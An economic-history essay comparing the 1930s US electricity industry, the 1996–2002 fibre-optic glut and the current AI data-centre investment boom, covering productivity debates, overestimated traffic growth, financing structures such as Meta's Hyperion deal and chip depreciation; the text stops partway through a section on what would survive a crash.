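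Electricity sales fell much less, by 15% between 1929 and 1932, and passed their 1929 level in 1935. Industrial use fell 23% in those three years, but household use rose 22% as people went on buying appliances. The average household customer used about three times as much electricity in 1942 as around 1920.

The nominal household price of electricity fell every year, but the real price rose 15% from 1929 to 1933 because other consumer prices fell faster. Regulated rates change slowly, and much of a utility's cost was bond interest, which was fixed in dollars. The real price was below its 1929 level by 1935 and 31% below it by 1941.

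Average prices are an imperfect measure of rates. Utilities usually charged less for each additional block of electricity, so a household's average price fell when it used more, even if the rate schedule did not change. The average price across all customers rose from 2.6 cents in 1929 to 2.8 cents in 1932, partly because the factories that paid the lowest rates were buying less.

The underlying cost of generation improved more slowly than before. The fuel needed per kWh fell 4.9% a year from 1902 to 1932 but only 1.2% a year from 1932 to 1941. New stations were the main way to save fuel, and companies were building few of them. Most of the later savings probably came from using existing plants more heavily. Generation grew over 8% a year from 1932 to 1941 while capacity grew less than 2.5%, so each kilowatt of capacity produced about 60% more electricity in 1941 than in 1932.

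### Was the Depression technically productive?

The economist Alexander Field thinks the utilities were part of a wider pattern. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), he argues that productivity grew faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period of American history. In an interview quoted in The Past Speaks' *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), he said that the economy produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no more hours of work or private capital.

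| Growth in multifactor productivity per year | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private non-farm economy | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Electric utilities | 2.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Railways | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Telephones | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Field calculated these rates from annual data by the economist John Kendrick. Other evidence is consistent with them. Manufacturers kept hiring research scientists and engineers during the worst years of the Depression, and the number they employed rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. New roads also made trucking and distribution more efficient.

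Field disputes the view of many economists that wartime production explained the country's high productivity in the late 1940s. He argues that by the end of 1941 the government had spent only 2.5% of its military total for 1941–45, too little for much learning to have spread to civilian industry.

The result depends on the choice of years. Kendrick himself found slower growth in 1929–37 (1.6% a year) than in the 1920s (2.0%). Field objects that unemployment was 3.2% in 1929 and still 14.3% in 1937, so the comparison is between a boom year and an incomplete recovery. Ending in 1941 instead has similar problems, because unemployment was still 9.9% and defence orders were already raising output. Gould's index of electricity output, which gives more weight to higher-priced sales, rose 14% in 1941 alone.

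Measuring capital is also difficult. The economist Robert Gordon once found that productivity grew fastest in 1928–50, then revised the capital figures because companies kept old buildings and machines longer when they could not afford new ones. Counting more capital in use leaves less output growth to attribute to productivity, and the revision puts 1950–64 narrowly ahead, at 1.13% a year compared with 1.05% for 1928–50. Field replies that old equipment is worth less in use than new equipment, and that Gordon's revision ignores this. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, who extended the estimates to 1941 and measured the quality of labour more carefully, also conclude that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest productivity growth. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle*, still maintains that they did.

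The utilities' record supports a narrower version of the thesis. Their output per unit of input grew 5.55% a year for twelve years, or by a factor of 1.91. Gould's weighted index of output rose by the same factor, so the industry nearly doubled its output with about the same total inputs. Some of the gain came from technical progress, such as better transmission and links between systems, but much of it came from using spare capacity in plant that investors had paid for by 1930, which an industry can do only once. The 5.55% rate is good evidence that a cost trend can survive a financial collapse, but weaker evidence that invention sped up.

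### How electricity differed from the railways

British and American railway companies had built competing lines to the same towns. American utilities competed for city centres in the 1890s, but by the 1920s regulated monopolies made such duplication rare, so promoters could not all count the same customers. Regulation did nothing to prevent financial excess in the layers above the operating companies, but it helped keep that excess from leading to surplus power stations.

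Demand was also steadier. The share of American homes with electricity rose from 8% in 1907 to 67% in 1932, when it was still only 11% for farms. Many households had yet to connect, and those that had were still adding appliances. The utilities needed only a continuation of decades of growth, whereas the railways of the 1840s had needed traffic to multiply within a few years. The Depression interrupted the growth in electricity demand for about six years.

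The third difference was that electricity became cheaper to produce. Each generation of power stations needed less fuel per kilowatt-hour than the last, whereas British railways cost as much per mile in the 1840s as in the 1830s. Lower costs let utilities cut prices and find new uses for their plant even as their parent companies failed. Fuel savings slowed after 1932, which suggests that utilities could not have kept doing this indefinitely without new investment, but spare capacity let them delay that investment for most of a decade.

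Even so, the growth of electricity use was easy to misjudge. Gould fitted a curve to output since 1902 and found that growth had slowed from 17.8% a year in 1900 to 4.7% in 1940. The curve peaked in 1955 when extended forward. Gould rightly warned against using it as a forecast, since Americans used 2.6 times as much electricity in 1970 as in 1955.

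## The American fibre-optic boom, 1996 to 2002

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. American telecom companies more than doubled the length of their fibre routes between 1996 and 2000, from 143,000 to 320,000 miles. Internet traffic was about doubling every year, but many of the companies expected it to grow more than tenfold every year.

### The 100-day claim

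UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between cities. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days to a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi. The white paper quoted that estimate from UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998. As late as September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

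Traffic had grown almost that fast for two years. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimate in *Growth of the Internet* that American backbones carried 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994 and about 1,500 in December 1996, a doubling every 112 days. Web browsers and flat monthly prices had just turned an academic network into a consumer service. Traffic had doubled about once a year before 1995, and it returned to that pace in 1997.

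Two years of data are a weak basis for a four-year forecast, even when nothing unusual has happened. Under Farmer and Lafond's simpler error formula, two thirds of such a forecast's expected squared error would come from misjudging the growth rate.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. The table shows growth since December 1996, with the estimated range calculated from Coffman and Odlyzko's figures.

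| Years later | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Estimated traffic | Ratio of the two paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6× | 2× | 1.7× to 2.7× | 6 |
| 2 | 158× | 4× | 3.3× to 5.3× | 39 |
| 3 | 1,980× | 8× | 6.7× to 11× | 250 |
| 4 | 24,800× | 16× | 13× to 23× | 1,550 |

If the claim had held, American backbones would have carried about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That would have been about 750,000 bits per second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users. As Odlyzko pointed out at the time in *Internet growth*, most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

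Most network companies kept their traffic figures secret, so the growth rate is uncertain. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year, and the consulting firm RHK estimated growth at about 200% a year. Even at RHK's rate, traffic would grow only 81-fold in four years, about 1/300 of the claimed growth.

WorldCom later explained that the 100-day figure referred to the capacity of UUNET's own network. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, agrees that UUNET's executives mostly meant capacity. This makes the figure even worse evidence of demand, because capacity measures what a company has built. Anyone who mistook this capacity for customer traffic had a reason to build more, which would have added to the glut.

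### Evidence that investors ignored

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) published the correct growth rate of internet traffic, about 100% a year, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* two years before the boom peaked. Yet in late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. According to Odlyzko, Crowe presented this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

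Some investors also believed that new capacity would create its own traffic. Jack Grubman, an influential Wall Street analyst, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Records from academic networks contradicted this. When Britain's JANET network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, it reported in a press release that usage had risen quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily statistics and found that traffic had grown by less than a third.

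The Swiss academic network's link to the United States provides a longer test. Its capacity grew 165% a year between 1996 and early 2001, often in sudden jumps, while traffic from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year. Tripling the capacity of the congested link in December 1998 produced only a brief spurt in traffic.

Investors could also have compared the companies' statements. In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) notes that Global Crossing, another builder of fibre networks, said traffic was doubling each year, while WorldCom claimed tenfold growth.

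### How much the companies spent

The most widely quoted investment figures come from *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, in which Doms added up the capital expenditure of listed American telecom companies. This spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 21% a year, then fell 25% in 2001 and further to $49 billion in 2002. Census Bureau data show a fall of only 7% in 2001, but Doms considers the larger fall more plausible, given the bankruptcies and the drop in equipment makers' sales.

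The $121 billion includes mobile and local telephone networks, so most accounts that treat it as fibre spending overstate the fibre boom. Companies that built long-distance fibre networks did have the largest rise and fall of any group. American long-distance carriers laid 4 million kilometres of fibre strands in 2001, nearly 6 million fewer than in 2000, according to Lightwave's *After the fall*.

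The share of GDP depends on which spending one counts:

| Spending counted | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All telecom capital expenditure in 2000 | $121 billion | 1.2% |
| The part above the 1995 level | $74 billion | 0.7% |
| Odlyzko's total for the whole bubble | $150 billion | 1.5% |

The first share agrees with the 1.2% peak for telecom and fibre in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). It is the right share to compare with the 7.3% that British railway investment reached in 1847. Odlyzko's 1.5% is several years of investment divided by a single year's GDP, and the same method gives 40% for the railways.

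### How better equipment made the glut worse

While companies laid more fibre, engineers greatly increased how much data each fibre could carry. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends several colours of light through one fibre at once, and each colour carries a separate stream of data, called a channel. The fibre's owner can add channels by changing the equipment at the ends and along the route.

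Doms reports that a fibre carried one channel before 1996. In 1996 a leading system carried eight channels at 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second each, or 20 gigabits per second in total. By 2000 the best systems carried 160 channels and a total of 400 gigabits per second, so capacity per fibre had risen 20-fold in four years.

According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the total length of long-distance fibre strands grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and WDM raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. By the logarithm rule, better equipment accounts for 74% of that growth and extra fibre for 26%.

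Demand for long-distance capacity grew only about fourfold, because the internet was still a small part of the network. The growth rates Odlyzko gives for late 1997 reproduce this figure if they hold for four years:

| Use | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.7 |
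| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have grown almost 2,500-fold. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have left a severe shortage, so Crowe's conclusion followed from the false growth rate.

At the true rate of demand growth, potential capacity grew about 125 times as much as demand. Without the improvement in WDM, the fivefold increase in fibre would have roughly matched the fourfold increase in demand. The 125 is approximate because it uses Odlyzko's 100-fold gain from WDM, whereas Doms gives a 20-fold gain for a slightly different period. With Doms's figure, potential capacity still grew 25 times as much as demand.

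A falling unit cost can therefore undermine the spending trend. It reduces the need for new cables when owners can expand old ones cheaply, and it lowers the price that every network can charge. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years to 2002. If traffic doubles while its price falls 65%, revenue falls 30% (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). If traffic had grown 12.6-fold, revenue would have more than quadrupled despite the same price cut.

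Better equipment also made older networks obsolete. In 2002, operators retired the first transatlantic fibre cable, which could carry 0.56 gigabits per second. A single channel on the newest cables carried 10 gigabits per second, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003).

### How much of the fibre was in use

The best-known measure of the glut is the estimate that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. It comes from Dreazen's article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which credits the research firm TeleGeography. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*, a box in the World Development Report 2026, still repeats it. Other estimates from the period range from 1% to 35%, largely because they measure different things.

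A fibre strand is "lit" if it has the equipment to carry data, and "dark" otherwise. A lit strand may use only a few of its possible channels, and those channels may be nearly empty most of the time. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) describes how people confused these measures, including several from the bank Merrill Lynch. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) reports another estimate from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA).

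| What is measured | Estimate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lit strands, as a share of all carriers' fibre | 35% (2001) | Merrill Lynch |
| Lit strands, as a share of backbone fibre | 25% (2002) | TIA |
| Average traffic, as a share of active capacity | 3% (2001) | Merrill Lynch |
| The same, with backup capacity treated differently | 10.7% (2002) | Merrill Lynch |
| Lit capacity into Chicago, as a share of what all the fibre could carry | 1.3% (2003) | TeleGeography |

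TeleGeography also estimated that about 10% of strands carried traffic and that 10% of the channels on those strands were lit, which amounts to about 1% of potential capacity. The 2.7% figure is therefore probably a share of potential capacity, although Dreazen describes it as a share of installed fibre.

None of these figures measures the share of money wasted. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable, so a sensible builder installs many spares. Networks also need spare capacity for peak traffic. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) puts average use in the late 1980s at about 15%, so 3% was about a fifth of normal.

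Some fibre makers went further and denied that there was a glut. In 2002 the manufacturer OFS Fitel estimated that peak traffic was ten times the average. It multiplied Merrill Lynch's 10.7% by ten to get peak use of 107% of capacity, and predicted a shortage by winter. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would use 54% to 64% of capacity. By November the TIA, which had also warned of a shortage, accepted that most routes between the largest cities had enough capacity for a year or two. It still expected shortages within cities, where companies had built much less.

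Most of the waste was in duplicated routes. Doms found that the United States had four nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. Twenty long-distance companies served Chicago and twenty served Minneapolis, compared with about five in each city ten years earlier. As with the railways to Harrogate, each company could count the same customers in its business plan. Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre was wasted.

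### Loans from investors and suppliers

The new companies sold shares and borrowed heavily through high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Like the American railways of the 1870s, they owed interest whether or not traffic arrived.

Equipment makers also lent money to their customers. In 1998 Lucent, then the largest American telecom equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided telephone and internet services to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

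Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment, sells it for $100 million and lends the customer the full price. The supplier can report a $40 million profit immediately. If the customer then fails and repays only $20 million, that profit becomes a $40 million loss. Until then, the sale makes demand for equipment look stronger, as suppliers' investments in AI laboratories can now. In a crash, the supplier's loans also go bad just as its sales fall.

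The telecom industry's debts exceeded $1 trillion worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). The World Development Report counts 23 telecom bankruptcies, ending with WorldCom's in 2002, then the largest in American history. By September of that year, WorldCom's known accounting irregularities exceeded $7 billion. Odlyzko thinks such accounting delayed the collapse by about a year.

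Customers noticed the crash much less than investors did. Odlyzko found that the industry's total service revenue was still rising, helped by mobile phones, while equipment makers' sales collapsed. Level 3 survived, although its shares had lost more than 95% of their value. Investors led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million in it so that it could start buying weaker rivals.

### What happened to traffic afterwards

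American internet traffic doubled in 2001 and grew another 85% in 2002, according to RHK's estimates. It was therefore 3.7 times as large as in 2000, while telecom capital expenditure had fallen by 60%. Companies could carry the extra traffic because they had so much idle capacity.

International networks kept growing for years in the same way. Cablefax's *TeleGeography long haul bandwidth demand grows* reports that the capacity they needed rose more than 22-fold in seven years, or about 55% a year. Operators met the demand largely by lighting more channels on their existing fibre. At that rate, demand would take about eleven years to grow 125-fold, the size of the excess in Odlyzko's figures. The glut persisted some years after the crash, when companies were using only about a quarter of the lit capacity across the Atlantic, according to Light Reading's *Internet Uses 85% of Bandwidth*.

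The eventual users were often not the customers the builders had planned for. According to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2022* (2022), content providers, which run large online services, accounted for 91% of the transatlantic capacity in use by 2020. By then they were using newer cables as well as those from the boom.

Exponential growth in use does not require exponential growth in spending. Doms calculates that the capacity of the best WDM systems grew 115% a year from 1996 to 2000, slightly faster than traffic. If the price of those systems had stayed level, a constant budget for transmission equipment would have kept up with traffic. An investor who correctly forecast that traffic would double every year could still have been badly wrong about how much companies needed to spend.

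Traffic grew more steadily than spending, but its growth rate changed too. Traffic rose almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, then doubled each year until 2001 and grew more slowly after that. In 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling for the rest of the decade. Traffic kept growing exponentially, but too slowly to absorb the extra capacity that soon.

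## The AI data-centre boom compared with earlier booms

Fibre companies put much of their money into trenches and cables that lasted for decades, whereas AI companies put most of theirs into computers. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for its power supply. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion.

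Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, uses this figure to estimate the cost of the whole American boom. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports that the estimate starts with planned projects totalling 509 gigawatts. In the central case, builders finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 117 later, and never finish 227, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The country now has about 57 gigawatts.

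Building 183 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt would cost $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, because it also includes early spending on campuses that open after 2032. In the March draft of the same paper, the total was $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, so the dollar estimate rose by a quarter in six months.

Other forecasts cover different periods but imply similar annual spending. S&P Global Market Intelligence expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report from 金融界. Goldman Sachs projects $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, according to the think tank AEI. These two estimates and Van Nieuwerburgh's all come to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion a year. Some of this agreement is luck,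 because Van Nieuwerburgh counts everyone's spending in the United States, while S&P counts five companies' spending worldwide.

### Shares of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the projected boom would be larger, relative to the economy, than America's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecom booms. The table lists those estimates alongside others, including two for current AI spending from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

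| Boom | Spending counted | Years | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, projected | US data centres, power supply and computing equipment | Average, 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| AI, current | US data centres, computers and communications equipment | Autumn 2026 | 2.5% | Furman |
| AI, current | The part above the 2015–2022 trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | Furman |
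| British railways | All railway investment | Peak, 1847 | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| American railways | Railways without locomotives and rolling stock | Average, 1870–1890 | 2.2% | EconoTimes |
| American railways | Private railway investment | 1870s boom | 2–3% | Ahamed |
| US electrification | Electrification | Average, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US electrification | Private utilities' plant | Peak, 1924 | 0.9% | Gould |
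| US interstate highways | Highway construction | Average, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US telecom | Telecom and fibre | Average, 1996–2003 | 1.1% | EconoTimes |
| US telecom | All telecom capital expenditure | Peak, 2000 | 1.2% | Doms |
| US housing | Housing investment | Peak, 2005 | 6.6% | Slok |

The historical figures are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh said in October that the calculations use different bases and that the railway figure may be too low. Between the March and September drafts, the estimate for telecom rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of GDP, while the one for highways fell from 1.6% to just over 1%. The investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts American railways at 6%, far above Van Nieuwerburgh's average.

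AI has the highest average in the table, but British railways and American housing had higher peaks. British railway investment in 1847 took twice the share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI to average.

Comparing averages also makes the AI boom look larger, because the AI average comes from a forecast that includes no bust. The railway average includes the mid-1870s, when building nearly stopped, and the telecom average includes the crash. If AI spending ran at 3.6% of GDP for four years and then at a quarter of that rate for the next four, it would average 2.25%, almost exactly the railway figure.

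Estimates of today's share depend on what economists count. Furman's 2.5% includes computers that businesses would have bought anyway. In August, Goldman Sachs expected AI investment within the United States to reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, according to 第一财经's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI finance.

### Spending beyond cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying wages, suppliers and taxes but before buying buildings and machines. A company that invests less than this can expand without outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest hyperscalers will invest $800.5 billion in 2026 but generate only $707.1 billion in operating cash flow, which would be the first time their combined investment exceeded their cash flow. The investment figure includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out data centres that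 the companies rent.

In September, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Arete Research, a London firm, expected investment to take nearly all of the year's cash flow. After the companies reported their results in October, analysts raised their investment forecasts for the financial years 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion but their cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion. They now expect investment to exceed cash flow in all three years.

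The gap between the five companies' cash flow and their planned investment is still small. Without borrowing, they could in principle pay for 88% of the investment planned for 2026, though they would have no cash flow left for dividends or share purchases. The lack of borrowing would have a larger effect on how fast investment could grow. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* gives a forecast of $5.5 trillion in operating cash flow over five years. If those years begin with the $707 billion for 2026, the forecast implies that cash flow will grow about 22% a year, while investment has been growing about 70% a year.

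S&P's $5.8 trillion total also implies that spending growth will slow soon. If spending rises from $800 billion in 2026 by the 44% to 60% that forecasters expect in 2027, the total would leave only about $1.25 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030, little more than in 2027. But these forecasts have been unreliable so far. S&P's own total was $5.3 trillion as recently as August.

To invest more than they earn, the hyperscalers use several kinds of outside money:

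- **Leases.** A developer builds and owns the data centre, and the hyperscaler rents it. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that hyperscalers had promised $970 billion in future rent, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.
- **Joint ventures.** The hyperscaler owns the data centre together with outside investors.
- **Private credit.** Investment funds, not banks, lend directly to the borrower. *Financing the AI boom* estimates that such loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.
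- **Special-purpose vehicles.** Investors create a company to own a single project, which keeps the project's debts separate from those of its parent.

Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers' additional computing would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028 and that outside investors would provide more than half. Debt would cover about 40% of the total. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that debt often pays for 70% to 80% of the buildings, but its overall share is lower because the hyperscalers mostly buy the computing equipment with their own money.

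Lenders have begun to finance chips as well. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion plan in which a new company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to support the equipment's resale value, which protects the main lenders if the chips lose value too quickly.

### Meta's Hyperion deal

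Hyperion is a campus of about 2 gigawatts that will serve Meta. The project costs about $30 billion, but Meta has put in very little of the money. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the financing works:

1. Meta first owned the whole project. It then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 by issuing bonds that mature in 2049. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.
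3. Meta will be the only tenant, under a series of five four-year leases that starts in 2029. Its rent will pay the bondholders.
4. Meta can give up all or part of the campus whenever a lease ends. The venture would then sell that property, and Meta would cover any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

If the guaranteed price were $20 billion and a buyer paid only $12 billion (invented figures), Meta would owe the $8 billion difference. The guarantee gives lenders most of the safety of a twenty-year lease while letting Meta leave early, but it protects them only to the extent that Meta can pay.

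Debt finances 90% of the project, compared with 25% of the assets on Meta's own balance sheet. The owners have provided only about $3 billion, a fifth of it (about $600 million) from Meta.

The bonds pay 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow the money itself. One point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest will exceed $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Meta will pay this extra interest through higher rent. In return, Meta's balance sheet shows neither the later leases nor the guarantee, although Meta will owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this helps Meta keep the high share price of a software company.

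The $30 billion probably does not include the chips. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, buildings and power for 2 gigawatts come to $26 billion, and computing equipment would add $56 billion. If so, Meta would still have to pay for the computing equipment, which costs more than the buildings and power and is less durable.

In 1873, a loss of confidence left some American railways half-built. That is unlikely to happen to Hyperion, because its lenders provided their money in one sale, but a loss of confidence could still make lenders unwilling to finance the next campus.

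### Warnings from officials and lenders

In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* judged the risks to the economy and financial system moderate. But it warned that some deals might hide debt, and found that economic growth had slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* warns that the financial risks go beyond temporarily overpriced shares and may include lasting structural changes.

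Furman expects less damage if the boom ends. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate losing both the extra data-centre investment and the rise in AI share prices. In the simulation, growth fell by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The lost investment has a small effect because Furman assumes that about three quarters of the money pays for imports. The model does not include a financial crisis like the one that followed the failure of Jay Cooke's bank, and Furman says it is only one model and not the definitive truth.

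Lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. According to 第一财经, S&P gave Meta's credit rating a negative outlook on 30 October after forecasting that Meta would spend $71 billion more in 2027 than it brought in. In the same month, OpenAI reduced the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, briefly yielded about 16%. Its smaller rival Nscale had agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing, but in September it still had no binding commitment for the money it needed to do so.

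PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that Arun, a critic of data-centre finance, had feared that too many loans would fall due at once. Bond sales have since reduced that risk, but Arun still worries that companies are using long-term debt to buy assets that lose value quickly.

Hyperscalers may also owe more for AI than public information shows, according to S&P's head of digital infrastructure, who spoke at a roundtable in October (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

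### Revenue as a test of demand

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the new capacity would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return, if half of the revenue remained after running costs. Brown (2026) notes in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that this is roughly 9% of GDP in 2032. Other assumptions about costs and returns give figures from $2.3 trillion to $6.7 trillion.

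Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Their combined annualized revenue was about $108 billion. *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Van Nieuwerburgh used a similar figure, $100 billion, for the two companies.

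Revenue would have to grow about 80% a year to rise from $108 billion to $3.7 trillion by 2032. It would have to grow 66% a year to meet the lower requirement of $2.3 trillion, and nearly double every year to meet the higher one. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, but OpenAI's growth has become uncertain. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

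This comparison is only a rough test because other customers also use the data centres. Tunguz gives yearly growth of 37% for Amazon's cloud business, 43% for Microsoft's and 82% for Google's. But cloud revenue includes rent from AI laboratories, so adding it to the laboratories' own revenue would count some of the money twice.

Anthropic's finances are nevertheless better evidence of demand than investors had two years ago. Its third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate of its compute bill, whereas OpenAI's 2024 revenue covered only about half of its own. OpenAI still depends heavily on investors.

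In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs so far of a broad economic transformation in national output and employment data. Large gains could still follow slow ones, as they did when American factories adopted electricity, but companies with debts may not be able to wait that long.

### How construction times limit growth

Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. They estimated the lead time at each level of a laboratory's investment:

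| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

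They inferred from this table that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035, which implies average growth of 1.5× a year.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so a single delay of one year per step would move the date by less than two years, not five. Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate because they expect investors to wait and see what one project earns before paying for a much larger one. They are more confident about the slowdown than about its size. Elsewhere in the article they give a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and say that it could be four.

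Spending has not slowed as expected. OpenAI planned to triple its compute bill in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will invest over $720 billion this year, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Investors have paid for larger projects before they could tell whether the earlier ones would be profitable.

But spending is a weak test of a forecast about working computers, because companies pay for much of a campus before it opens and some of the 2026 increase reflected higher memory prices. Projects are also taking a long time. Edelman and Ho put Hyperion's lead time at four to five years, about twice the figure in their table for a very large data centre. The International Energy Agency reported in October that several regions had too little grid capacity and long queues for connections, and the Carnegie Endowment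 says US limits on grid capacity, permits and political support are tightening.

A determined company can still build quickly. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. The evidence so far supports the claim that the largest projects take longer, but not the assumption that investors will wait for results before starting the next ones. If investors keep starting projects before they see results, compute can grow faster than Edelman and Ho predicted, but more capacity will still be under construction when demand falls short of expectations.

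### What would survive a crash

Railway track and optical fibre stayed useful long enough for demand to catch up. Revenue per mile on British railways took eleven years to return to its 1845 level. Computing equipment, which makes up 68% of the cost of the data-centre campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes, would not stay useful that long.

A chip can still work after newer ones have made it uncompetitive, so estimates of its useful life depend on how quickly chips improve. The table applies three rates from earlier sections. The first comes from Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates, and the second is Wachter and Wachter's assumption about AI equipment. The third assumes that old chips lose value as fast as performance per dollar improves, as measured by Epoch AI.

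| Source of the rate | Value lost per year | Value left after 5 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 28% | 20% | 3% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Epoch AI's chip series | 33% | 14% | 1% |

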